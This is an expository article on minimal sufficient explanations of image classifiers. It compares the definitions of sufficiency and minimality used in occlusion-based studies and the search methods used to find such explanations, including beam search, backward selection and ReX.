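# Minimal sufficient explanations of image classifiers, and how to tell compositional from disjunctive use of evidence

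## What happens when parts of an image are hidden from a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "school bus" or "goldfinch". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on labelled examples. Even with access to those settings, it is hard to tell which parts of a picture led to a given answer. One way to find out is to cover part of the picture, run the classifier again and see how the answer changes. Doing this systematically yields minimal sufficient explanations, which are the smallest sets of image regions that, shown alone, still produce nearly the same answer as the whole picture.

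### What the classifier puts out

An image classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one for each category (or class), that add up to 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard arrangement, in which a colour image passes through a series of layers and a final step, the softmax, turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

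"Confidence" here means the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts for the full image. If a network gives "goldfinch" 0.95 on a photograph and 0.30 once the bird's head is covered, its confidence has dropped, even if another class now has a higher probability. Confidence need not match how often the classifier is right.

Most of the classifiers discussed below learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version that became standard through a yearly competition. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (kept out of training and used for checking) and 100,000 test images. The pictures came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers confirmed that each one contained the object it was labelled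 with. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. ImageNet is old for the field, but *ViT-5* (2026), which presents a recent network design, still describes it as the most widely used benchmark for this kind of network.

Several features of ImageNet affect what happens when parts of an image are hidden. Each image has a single label, even if it shows other objects. In the average category, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture, which leaves a lot of background that a classifier can use. Pictures contain 1.61 instances of the object on average, so hiding one bird may leave another visible. Many classes are also similar (120 of them are dog breeds), so the evidence for one label over another can be a small detail.

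### Three families of network

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Each later layer applies filters to the maps from the layer before, so deeper units respond to larger and more complex patterns. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to textures, and still later ones to dog faces and birds' legs. Because the same filter runs over every position, the network can detect a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. VGGNet and ResNet, which appear often below, are standard examples. Convolutional networks became dominant in the field in 2012, when one won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up.

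The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), adapts a design from language processing with as few changes as possible. It cuts the image into fixed squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers and treats the squares like words in a sentence. Self-attention then updates each square using a weighted mix of information from all the squares, so opposite corners of the image can interact from the first layer. The network has to learn almost everything about spatial layout from data. When it was trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation (measures against overfitting), its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of ResNets of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

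ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from vision transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a ResNet and changed it step by step to resemble Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows. They cut the input into non-overlapping squares, enlarged the filters to 7 by 7 and removed some of the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network, but they never added attention. Before making any of these changes, they trained the ResNet with the newer recipe, which alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. A difference between an old convolutional network and a new transformer may therefore come from their training.

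ConvNeXts and vision transformers are both still in use. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model from 2025, comes in both versions, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests both on ultrasound images. Modern designs have similar accuracy on full images. *MAPS* (2026) lists ImageNet accuracies of 82.52% for a small ConvNeXt, 81.47% for a small Swin and 81.07% for a mid-sized vision transformer. Accuracy doesn't show which parts of a photograph a network depends on, so two networks with the same accuracy could depend on quite different parts.

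### Covering part of the picture

An occlusion test hides chosen parts of an image and records the change in the classifier's output. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs to test whether their network was identifying the object itself or relying on its surroundings. One photograph showed a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. For most positions of the square, the top label stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that class fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the label became "tennis ball". In a second photograph, of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so the strongest feature did not show what the prediction depended on most.

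The test needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a guide to explanation methods for tissue images, lists this as a strength but also notes that a large cover may hide several features at once, a small one gives noisy results, and the computation grows with the number of regions.

Later work on sufficient explanations mostly replaces the sliding square with a fixed grid. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. The experimenter shows or hides each patch as a unit, and a mask is the choice of which patches (or, in some methods, which pixels) stay visible. The grid is deliberately coarse because a very fine mask can flip a prediction by disturbing a few pixels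 in a way that is unrelated to how the classifier handles ordinary pictures.

From here on, "patch" always means a cell of the occlusion grid, although people also use the word for the input squares of a vision transformer. On an image 224 pixels wide, an occlusion patch is 32 pixels across and covers four of the transformer's 16-pixel squares.

Something has to fill the hidden area. A standard classifier expects a colour value at every pixel, and no value means "nothing here": black is a colour like any other. As Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, point out, neural networks cannot fully ignore an input, which is why experimenters resort to masks in the first place. The filling comes from a baseline image, and the rule for combining the two is simple. If $x$ is the value of a pixel in the original image, $b$ its value in the baseline image, and $m$ is 1 where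 the mask shows the pixel and 0 where it hides it, then the classifier receives

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\,b.$$

The usual baselines are a constant value, such as zero (black), and a heavily blurred copy of the same photograph. A constant leaves a sharp border around the hidden region, and networks respond strongly to edges. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, used black for their main results and blur for comparison. With blur, regions of a given size were enough to explain more of the images, and they suspect that the false borders had lowered the classifier's confidence. However, too little blur leaves the object recognisable. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same group at Oregon State University, recommends running the classifier on the completely blurred picture to make sure that its confidence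 there is close to 0. No baseline is perfectly neutral, and the remaining distortions limit what any occlusion test can establish.

### Enough on its own, or impossible to do without

Occlusion can test whether a region of an image is necessary or sufficient for a classifier's prediction. The region is necessary if hiding only that region changes the prediction, and sufficient if it supports the prediction when everything else is hidden. The Pomeranian's face was necessary, since the classifier no longer labelled the dog a Pomeranian when the face was covered. Sliding a grey square over the photograph doesn't show whether the face was also sufficient, because the rest of the image stays visible.

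Part of an image can be sufficient for a classification without being necessary for it. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* includes a photograph of a school bus in which one small area, shown alone, was enough for a confident classification, but removing that area from the full picture did not lower the confidence. Other parts of the bus evidently carried enough evidence to take its place. Whether an area is necessary therefore depends on what else is visible, and this one might become necessary if those other parts were hidden too.

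Sufficiency tests can also reveal when a classifier is right for the wrong reasons. The same retrospective describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to recognise COVID-19. For some patients, a printed character in the corner of the film was enough to produce the diagnosis, even with the chest blurred out. After the researchers removed such characters from the data, the classifiers generalised significantly better.

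### Why one score per region is not enough

The most common way to present the evidence behind a prediction is a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which gives each region of the image one importance score and displays the scores as colours. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how strongly the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Others use occlusion tests. Either way, a single score per region doesn't show how regions work together.

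Suppose an image has two patches, A and B, and three classifiers all have confidence 0.90 when both patches are visible and 0 when neither is.

| Visible patches | Both needed | Each adds half | Either will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B only | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The Shapley value, which underlies the popular scoring method SHAP, is the average confidence a patch adds over every order in which the patches could appear. It gives A and B 0.45 each in all three columns, so the three heatmaps are identical. Scoring each patch by the drop in confidence when only that patch is removed does separate the columns, but in the last one both patches score 0, the same as irrelevant background. Scoring each patch by the confidence it produces alone fails in the opposite case, giving both patches 0 when both are required for the classification. Finding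 out whether A can replace B requires testing the patches both separately and together.

Real images plausibly contain both compositional and disjunctive relations. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) illustrates them with a picture of a dog. Patches showing the nose, tongue and cheek form a snout pattern only when all of them are visible, while either of two spotted regions is enough for the speckle pattern.

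It is harder to say how often this matters in practice for images than for tabular data. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) compared pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP scores, using eight real datasets and six kinds of model. In 45–57% of those pairs, the two features acted in different ways, for instance one on its own and the other only in combination. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested heatmap methods on artificial data built from logical AND and OR rules, where the correct answer is known. None of the methods captured all the needed information in every scenario.

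Shitole and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch that VGGNet classified correctly and made two heatmaps of it with different methods. They then found three regions of the photograph that VGGNet classified as a goldfinch with high confidence when each was shown alone. Someone looking at either heatmap might not have marked these regions as important. It also wouldn't be clear from a heatmap that there were several such regions, any one of which was enough.

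People who rely on heatmaps seem to have trouble predicting how covering parts of an image will affect a classifier's confidence. In an experiment by Shitole and colleagues, 60 students looked at pairs of partly covered photographs and chose the one for which the classifier would keep the higher confidence. Students with heatmaps averaged 5.3 or 5.4 correct answers out of 10, depending on the heatmap method, while guessing would give 5. Students with a diagram of several sufficient regions, which showed how confidence changed as patches were removed from each, averaged 8.6. According to the group's retrospective, the task used images with multiple explanations. A single heatmap should do worst on such images, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random sample.

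The goldfinch example leaves two questions open. The first is which sets of patches are sufficient without containing any unnecessary patches. The second is how the classifier combines patches. It may build up confidence from many parts jointly, so that losing a few lowers its confidence gradually (compositional use of evidence), or it may need only one of several small sets (disjunctive use).

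## What counts as a minimal sufficient explanation?

VGGNet recognised the goldfinch from any of three separate regions. Counting such regions requires a rule for how much of the original output a region must preserve and when it contains nothing unnecessary. Researchers disagree on both points, and a region that qualifies under one rule can fail under another.

### The ratio definition

Let $x$ be the full image and $N$ a set of patches. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's confidence on the full image, and $f(N)$ for the probability it gives to the same class when only the patches in $N$ are visible and the baseline image fills the rest. Under the definition that Shitole and colleagues proposed, $N$ is a minimal sufficient explanation (or sufficient mask, for short) if

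$$f(N) \ge 0.9\,f(x), \qquad\text{while}\qquad f(N') < 0.9\,f(x)\ \text{ for every proper subset } N' \text{ of } N.$$

A proper subset is what remains of $N$ after taking away one or more patches. So the visible patches have to preserve at least 90% of the original confidence, and no smaller selection from them may do so. Jiang and colleagues call the quotient $f(N)/f(x)$ the likelihood ratio. (Statisticians use the same name for something else.)

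Suppose a classifier gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.95 on a photograph. A set of patches is then sufficient if it gets at least 0.855, which is 90% of 0.95. If the patches showing the head and one wing get 0.88 together, their likelihood ratio is about 0.93, so they are sufficient. They are also minimal if the head alone, the wing alone and the completely blurred picture all get less than 0.855. The blurred picture must be checked because it represents the empty set of patches, which is also a proper subset. If the empty set were sufficient, it would be the only minimal explanation of the image.

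The 0.9 threshold is a convention. Shitole and colleagues chose it as a high enough fraction, and Jiang and colleagues kept it. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) still uses it, but with superpixels (irregular regions of similar pixels) instead of a grid. A lower threshold tends to give smaller explanations, because any set that keeps 90% of the confidence contains a minimal set that keeps 80%.

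Shitole and colleagues treat an image's explanations as a logical formula. AND joins the patches within an explanation, since all of them must be visible, and OR joins the explanations, since any one is enough. The formula contains no NOT, so revealing another patch can never make it false. Real classifiers do not quite behave this way, which affects what "minimal" means.

### Where the idea came from

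The term predates its use on images. Shitole and colleagues took it from *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009), in which Khan, Poupart and Black wanted to justify the advice of automated planners, such as which courses a student should take next. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The planner recommends the action with the highest expected total reward, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's expected frequency by its reward and adding the results.

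Khan and colleagues define an explanation as a list of some of these terms. It is sufficient if the listed terms are enough to prove that the recommended action beats every alternative, even when every omitted outcome earns the lowest possible reward. It is minimal if no sufficient explanation has fewer terms. In their course-advising system, one term was enough in 134 of 182 cases, and the other 48 needed two.

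The image version is weaker in two ways. Khan and colleagues assumed the worst case for everything they left out, whereas Shitole and colleagues test only one way of filling the hidden area. Khan and colleagues also required the fewest terms overall, while a minimal sufficient explanation of an image only requires that no proper subset of it is sufficient, so another explanation of the same image may be smaller.

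A closer ancestor is the "sufficient input subset" of Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, who worked with text, DNA sequences and images. They replaced hidden features with their average values in the data and set a fixed threshold for the output, such as 0.85 for a positive judgement of a beer's aroma. They looked for a collection of non-overlapping subsets with these properties:

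- each subset reaches the threshold on its own;
- no proper subset of it does;
- whatever is left of the input after hiding the whole collection falls short.

A fixed threshold of 0.85 excludes any image on which the classifier's confidence is only 0.6. The ratio definition sets a separate threshold for each image (0.54 when the confidence is 0.6), so it covers every image, including those on which the classifier is close to guessing. It also has no counterpart to the third property, and it lets explanations share patches.

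### Keeping the top label

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) instead defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels for which the classifier's top label stays the same when a masking colour covers all the other pixels. The classifier's confidence in that label doesn't matter.

This test comes from the theory of actual causality, which concerns when one particular event caused another. In Joseph Halpern's version, an explanation must guarantee the outcome and contain part of an actual cause of it. Chockler and Halpern (2024) proved in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that the causal requirement follows from the others if each pixel can change without affecting the rest and some change to the image would alter the label. For images, that leaves sufficiency and minimality. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use this definition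 in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* to find small edits that would change a classifier's label for a scan from "healthy" to "diseased".

Chockler and colleagues object that the ratio definition considers only the original class. A mask can preserve 90% of the confidence in that class while another class scores higher. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, add that the problem is worst for images the model classifies with low confidence, where even a fairly high threshold can admit masks that reveal very little about the classification.

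For example, a classifier might label an image "ox" with confidence 0.20, while the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.80. Under the ratio definition, the confidence threshold would be 0.18.

| Visible part | "ox" | Highest other class | Likelihood ratio | Ratio at least 0.9? | Top label still "ox"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| Mask A | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.95 | yes | no |
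| Mask B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.20 | no | yes |

Mask A passes the ratio test even though the classifier's top label for it is a different class, with more than twice the probability of "ox". It seems odd to say that these pixels explain the label "ox".

However, this objection applies only to images where the classifier's confidence is below about 0.56. Above that level, 90% of the confidence is more than 0.5, and a class with a probability above 0.5 always comes top because probabilities add up to 1. A mask that passes therefore can't have a different top label. With a threshold close to zero, a passing mask could have a different top label on any image.

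Chockler and colleagues ran the search method of Shitole and colleagues on ResNet50 with a small version of the ImageNet validation set, and recorded where the explained class ranked in the output for each mask. At the usual threshold of 0.9, the explained class ranked first for 3,698 of 3,923 masks, or 94%. The share was lower on two other image collections, at 86% on ECSSD and 84% on Pascal VOC (though the counts they print for Pascal VOC work out at 79%). When they lowered the threshold to 0.01, the share on ImageNet fell to 2%, and in one case the explained class ranked 831st out of 1,000.

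The 2% figure has little bearing on the definition as people use it. Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold to match their own tool, which has no confidence requirement by default, and neither Shitole and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues used a threshold close to 0.01. The more worrying result is that 6% of masks on ImageNet lost the top label at a threshold of 0.9. Checking the top label as well fixes this defect.

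### How weak can a top label be?

The top-label test has the opposite weakness. With 1,000 classes, a class can come top with a probability barely above 0.001, so Mask B passes even though it loses four fifths of the confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a real example, a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. Their sufficient set of pixels keeps the label, but with confidence 0.04, a likelihood ratio of about 0.07.

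Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such sets may have very low confidence and leave open whether the result becomes meaningless below some level. The lenient test probably also helps explain why top-label explanations are smaller. Chockler and colleagues' explanations covered about 8% of the image on average, compared with about 14% for the ratio method at 0.9. Part of that gap must arise because Chockler and colleagues' tool selects individual pixels, while the ratio method has to take whole patches.

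Low confidence is a serious drawback when studying how a classifier combines evidence. To see whether confidence falls gradually or collapses as patches are removed, one has to start with a set of patches that preserves most of the confidence. If the set starts at 0.04, confidence has almost no room to fall, so the two patterns are hard to distinguish.

Kelly and Chockler's remedy is a "δ-confident" explanation, which has to keep both the top label and at least a fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence. With $\delta = 0.9$, Mask A fails on the label and Mask B on the confidence. At this $\delta$, the ratio test already guarantees the label for images with confidence above about 0.56, so the combined rule and the ratio definition accept exactly the same sets for those images, provided they use the same patches and baseline. The two camps are therefore closer than their exchanges suggest,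 at least on those images.

One criticism of the ratio definition rests on a misreading. Jiang and colleagues found an average of 6.8 to 12.6 minimal sufficient explanations per image, depending on which of 13 networks they tested. Chockler and colleagues cite them as having discovered that the definition can yield thousands for a single image, but those thousands were sub-explanations. A sub-explanation is a proper subset of the patches in a minimal sufficient explanation, so its likelihood ratio is below 0.9 by definition. Jiang and colleagues counted the sub-explanations whose ratios stayed above lower levels, and at the 50% level the averages ranged from about 250 to about 7,300 per image. These counts measure how gradually confidence falls when patches are removed, and Jiang and colleagues did not offer the sub-explanations as explanations in their own right.

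### Keeping the label whatever the hidden pixels contain

Both tests so far use a fixed filling, such as blur or black. Researchers who work with formal logic use a much stricter standard. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the label for every possible value of all the other features. If $x_S$ stands for the visible part of the image and $z$ for the contents of the hidden part, the condition is

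$$\text{label}(x_S, z) = \text{label}(x) \quad \text{for every possible } z.$$

This is closer to what Khan and colleagues meant by "sufficient", because it allows for the worst case. It is very demanding when applied literally to photographs. For the face of the Pomeranian in the earlier occlusion test to be sufficient, the classifier would have to keep the label "pomeranian" whether the hidden area contained blur or a large, sharp picture of a tennis ball. A set that preserves the label under every possible filling may have to include most of the image. Establishing the guarantee also requires a mathematical proof, since nobody can run the classifier on every filling.

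Sufficiency can also be defined less strictly. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts definitions of sufficiency by how the hidden part is filled. Baseline sufficiency uses one fixed filling, as the ratio test and the top-label test do. Probabilistic sufficiency draws the hidden values at random and requires the label to stay the same with at least a stated probability. Robust sufficiency requires the label to stay the same for every filling within a small distance of the original pixels, which rules out the tennis ball. A robust explanation can still fail the baseline test, because a heavily blurred or black background may lie outside that distance.

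Abductive explanations share a weakness with the top-label test, because they preserve the label but not necessarily the confidence. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) calculated the lowest confidence among all the cases such an explanation covers. It was often much lower than the confidence on the case being explained. Adding a minimum confidence to the definition raised the lowest confidence and made the explanations only modestly longer. They tested boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees) on two-class problems, so their result does not show how much longer explanations of images would become.

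### Can more of the picture make things worse?

Kelly and Chockler also consider a condition weaker than the abductive one. The label must stay the same whichever other parts of the original photograph are revealed. A set of pixels that is sufficient for "ladybug" may fail this condition, even though one would expect more pixels from the same photograph of a ladybug only to support the label.

That would be true of a monotone classifier, one whose support for a class never falls when more of the image is revealed. In symbols, $f(N \cup \{p\}) \ge f(N)$ for every set $N$ and every extra patch $p$. ResNet50 is not monotone. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (their paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. ResNet50 labeled the whole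 photograph "ladybug".

Any set with a likelihood ratio above 1 also illustrates this, because revealing the rest of the picture lowers the confidence. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin example, a larger set of pixels reached a confidence of 0.757, while the full photograph reached only 0.6.

In earlier causal work, Chockler and colleagues treated a test on one image, with everything outside the explanation masked, as equivalent to a test on all partial maskings. The ladybug example shows that the two can differ for a real network. An explanation that is "sufficient" in the baseline sense is therefore sufficient when everything else is masked, but may not be when some of the rest is restored.

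### Three meanings of "minimal"

A lack of monotonicity also makes "minimal" ambiguous. The weakest meaning is that removing any one patch breaks sufficiency. A stronger meaning, which the ratio definition uses and theorists call subset-minimality, is that no proper subset is sufficient. The strongest is that no sufficient set in the image has fewer patches.

It may not be obvious how the first two could differ. Suppose an image has three patches and the likelihood ratios are as follows.

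| Visible patches | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.40 |
| A | 0.92 |
| B | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 |
| None | 0 |

A search that deletes one patch at a time would start from all three patches. Removing C leaves a ratio of 0.60, removing B leaves 0.70 and removing A leaves 0.40. All of these are below 0.9, so the search would stop and report A, B and C. But A alone reaches 0.92, so the three-patch set contains a sufficient proper subset and is not a minimal sufficient explanation under the ratio definition. The search misses A because adding a patch can lower the ratio. Revealing B next to A lowers it from 0.92 to 0.60, much as the extra pixels did in the ladybug example.

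For a monotone classifier, a sufficient set $N$ is subset-minimal if no single patch can be removed without making it insufficient. Suppose $N$ had a sufficient proper subset $N'$, and let $p$ be a patch in $N$ but not in $N'$. Removing only $p$ from $N$ leaves a set that contains $N'$. By monotonicity, the classifier's confidence on this set is at least as high as on $N'$, so the set is also sufficient. This contradicts the assumption that no single patch can be removed from $N$.

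For real classifiers, testing features one at a time does not guarantee that a subset is minimal. Carter and colleagues guarantee only that no single feature can be removed from their subsets, which they describe as an approximate form of minimality. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sufficiency when the hidden values are drawn at random. They show that deleting features one at a time does not always produce a subset-minimal explanation of a single prediction.

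On a coarse grid, the gap is easy to close. The explanations that Jiang and colleagues found contain between 5.5 and 8.8 patches on average. A set of seven patches has 127 proper subsets, seven of which are single deletions, and a classifier can run on all of them quickly. The pixel sets that Kelly and Chockler's tool finds contain about 2,200 pixels on average, too many to test every subset. The top-label definition is exact, but the sets that people compute from it are only approximately minimal.

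Finding a set of the smallest possible size is harder still. A 7 by 7 grid allows $2^{49}$ masks, or about 563 trillion. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that for neural networks the problem is NP-complete even with a fixed baseline, so no known method can solve it efficiently in every case. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to find provably smallest sets for networks that process each input feature separately and add up the results, but ordinary image classifiers do not have that structure.

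Requiring the smallest sufficient set would be a mistake when studying disjunctive evidence. Suppose a goldfinch's head is sufficient alone, and so are a wing and the tail together, but neither the wing nor the tail is sufficient alone. Both sets are subset-minimal, and together they show that the classifier has two ways of reaching its answer. Requiring the smallest set would keep the head and discard the wing and tail.

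## How are minimal sufficient masks found?

Checking that a small set of patches is a minimal sufficient explanation is quick, but the set has to be found first. A classifier that processes 1,000 images a second would need almost 18,000 years to run on every possible mask of a 7 by 7 grid for one photograph, so practical methods test only a tiny fraction of the masks. They differ in which masks they test, and therefore in what they can guarantee.

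### How hard the problem is in theory

Chockler and colleagues state that deciding whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is DP-complete. The term comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. A problem in DP requires both an NP condition and a co-NP condition to hold, and the DP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known method solves them quickly in every case.

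For an explanation, the two conditions are that the set is sufficient and that no proper subset is. With a fixed baseline, one run of the classifier settles whether the set is sufficient, so the difficulty comes from minimality. A single smaller sufficient set disproves minimality, but proving it can mean ruling out every subset. (Strictly speaking, this puts the fixed-baseline problem in co-NP, which is part of DP. The DP-completeness result comes from an older definition of explanation in causal models. For anyone writing a search program, the difference hardly matters.)

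Knowing one explanation does not make it easier to find another. Chockler and colleagues show that deciding whether a set is an explanation different from a known one is also DP-complete. Their proof uses the whole image as the known explanation, which provides no useful information, so the task remains just as hard.

An image can also have a great many minimal explanations. None of them contains another, so Sperner's theorem limits their number, which for 49 patches is at most about 63 trillion. Chockler and colleagues reach this limit with an all-green image and a classifier that only checks whether at least half of the image is green. Any half of the image is then an explanation.

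These are worst cases. On a coarse grid, the practical problem is finding good candidates.

### Growing a set with beam search

Shitole and colleagues find candidates with beam search, a general technique that builds up several partial solutions side by side and regularly discards the weaker ones. The number it keeps is the beam width, $w$. Their version starts from a heatmap of the image, averaged within each patch to give 49 scores, and then proceeds as follows:

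1. Take the $w$ patches with the highest scores. Each one is a set containing a single patch.
2. Extend each set in 15 different ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-scoring patches that it does not already contain.
3. Run the classifier on all the extended sets, and keep the $w$ sets with the highest confidence in the original class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sets reach 90% of the confidence on the full image.

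Before each run, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 mask to the size of the photograph, slightly rounding the patches because the network might respond to sharp corners as if they were features.

With a beam width of 5, each round tests $5 \times 15 = 75$ sets. Getting from one patch to seven takes six rounds, so the search needs 450 runs, plus five if it also tests the single patches at the start. Some of the sets are duplicates, since "head plus wing" and "wing plus head" are the same set. By comparison, there are about 86 million ways to choose seven patches out of 49.

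The search needs less computation because it uses the heatmap to limit which patches it tries. It can expand a six-patch set only by adding one of the 15 highest-scoring patches outside it, so a seven-patch result never includes any of the 28 patches ranked below 21st. If a heatmap gives low scores to a region that would be sufficient alone, the search will miss it.

Beam search finds small sufficient sets much more often than revealing a heatmap's highest-ranked patches does. It tests patches in combination, while a heatmap ranks them one by one. Shitole and colleagues compared beam search on VGGNet with two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS. With at most ten patches visible, beam search found a sufficient set for about 80% of ImageNet images, while the heatmaps did so for about 50%.

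### Why a grown set may not be minimal

A set that has just reached the threshold may contain a patch that is no longer necessary. Suppose a search of width 1 starts with patch A, at a likelihood ratio of 0.50. It adds B, which raises the ratio to 0.70, and then C, which raises it to 0.92, and stops because the set has reached the threshold. The search never tested B and C without A. If those two patches also reach the threshold, with a ratio of 0.91, A is redundant and the three-patch set is not minimal.

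This can happen even with a monotone classifier. A wider beam makes it less likely, because B might also be among the starting patches. But the search can only reach a set through smaller sets it has kept. If three patches have little effect alone or in pairs but a large effect together, the search may discard every smaller set that leads to them. Beam search is therefore most likely to miss combinations in which every part is necessary.

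Shitole and colleagues write that the search continues until the sets satisfy the full definition, including minimality, but the steps they describe only measure the confidence of the growing sets. Anyone who reuses the procedure should also check all the proper subsets of each result, and replace the result with a smaller set if one is sufficient.

### Trying every combination of ten patches

Their other method is a restricted exhaustive search. It tests every combination of one to nine patches from the ten with the highest heatmap scores, starting with single patches. There are 1,022 such combinations, so the search needs computation of the same order as beam search.

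If the search tests smaller sets first, it can establish minimality exactly, because it will already have tested every smaller subset of any set drawn from these ten patches (except the completely hidden image, which takes one more run). It also finds every minimal explanation that lies within the ten, but none that includes an eleventh patch. Beam search has weaker guarantees but covers more of the picture, and Shitole and colleagues found more non-overlapping explanations with it.

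### Shrinking the image by backward selection

Carter and colleagues work in the opposite direction to find their sufficient input subsets. They start with every feature visible. At each step, they test the effect of hiding each remaining feature and permanently hide the one whose loss lowers the output least, until all are hidden. They then restore features in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold.

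The output can fall below the threshold and then recover as the search removes more features, so stopping at the first failure might give a set that is much too large.

The order of removal guarantees that removing any single feature from the result would drop the output below the threshold. Suppose the restored set has seven features. During removal, the procedure tried removing each of these features separately and chose the removal that left the highest output. The output for the resulting six-feature set is below the threshold, because otherwise the restoration would have stopped there. The other six removals gave outputs no higher, so those are below it too.

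Backward selection has an advantage when a classifier needs several parts at once. If a head and a wing are convincing only together, adding either one alone doesn't raise the classifier's score, so a search that adds one patch at a time has no reason to choose it. Backward selection removes patches instead, and because hiding either part lowers the score sharply, it hides other patches first.

To find more explanations, the procedure hides all the features in the first one and repeats the search on the rest, stopping when the remaining features no longer reach the threshold. Carter and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer for two idealised classifiers. In the first, the output is the maximum of several functions (a kind of logical OR), each of which depends on a separate group of features and reaches the threshold by itself. The procedure returns each group as its own explanation.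 In the second, the output is the minimum of those functions (a kind of AND), and the procedure returns one explanation containing all the groups.

Ruling out overlap keeps the number of explanations small, but if two explanations share a patch, the procedure can return only one of them.

On a 7 by 7 grid, the first pass takes $49 + 48 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}225$ runs. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, it would take about 1.26 billion. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) made the method practical for ImageNet in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They use the gradient with respect to the mask to estimate in one step how much each pixel matters, then hide a whole batch of pixels. With batches of 100, one pass takes about 500 gradient calculations. The resulting sets are still sufficient, but they may be larger than those from the original procedure, and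 many look like nonsense to people.

### Ranking pixels by responsibility

The methods so far work with fixed patches or individual pixels. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool that starts with large rectangles and divides them further where the evidence seems to be.

ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on their combinations. It then gives each rectangle a score, called its "responsibility". *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) explains that a part that is sufficient alone has a responsibility of 1, and one whose smallest sufficient combination has five parts has a responsibility of 1/5. A part that never helps has a responsibility of 0, and ReX drops it.

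ReX then cuts each useful rectangle into four again and repeats the process until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels. If two rectangles are only sufficient together, it keeps one fully visible while it divides the other, then swaps their roles.

A single random cut can give misleading scores. If the decisive object is exactly in the middle of the picture, all four rectangles may get the same score. ReX therefore repeats the process with different starting cuts, for example 20 times, and averages the scores for each pixel. It then reveals pixels from the highest score to the lowest until the classifier's top label matches its label for the full image.

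The final set is sufficient under the top-label test, because ReX runs the classifier on it. It is only approximately minimal because, as in beam search, a pixel added early may have become unnecessary by the end. The method also assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail if an important pixel had only unimportant ones around it, though they say they do not encounter this in practice. Their explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average.

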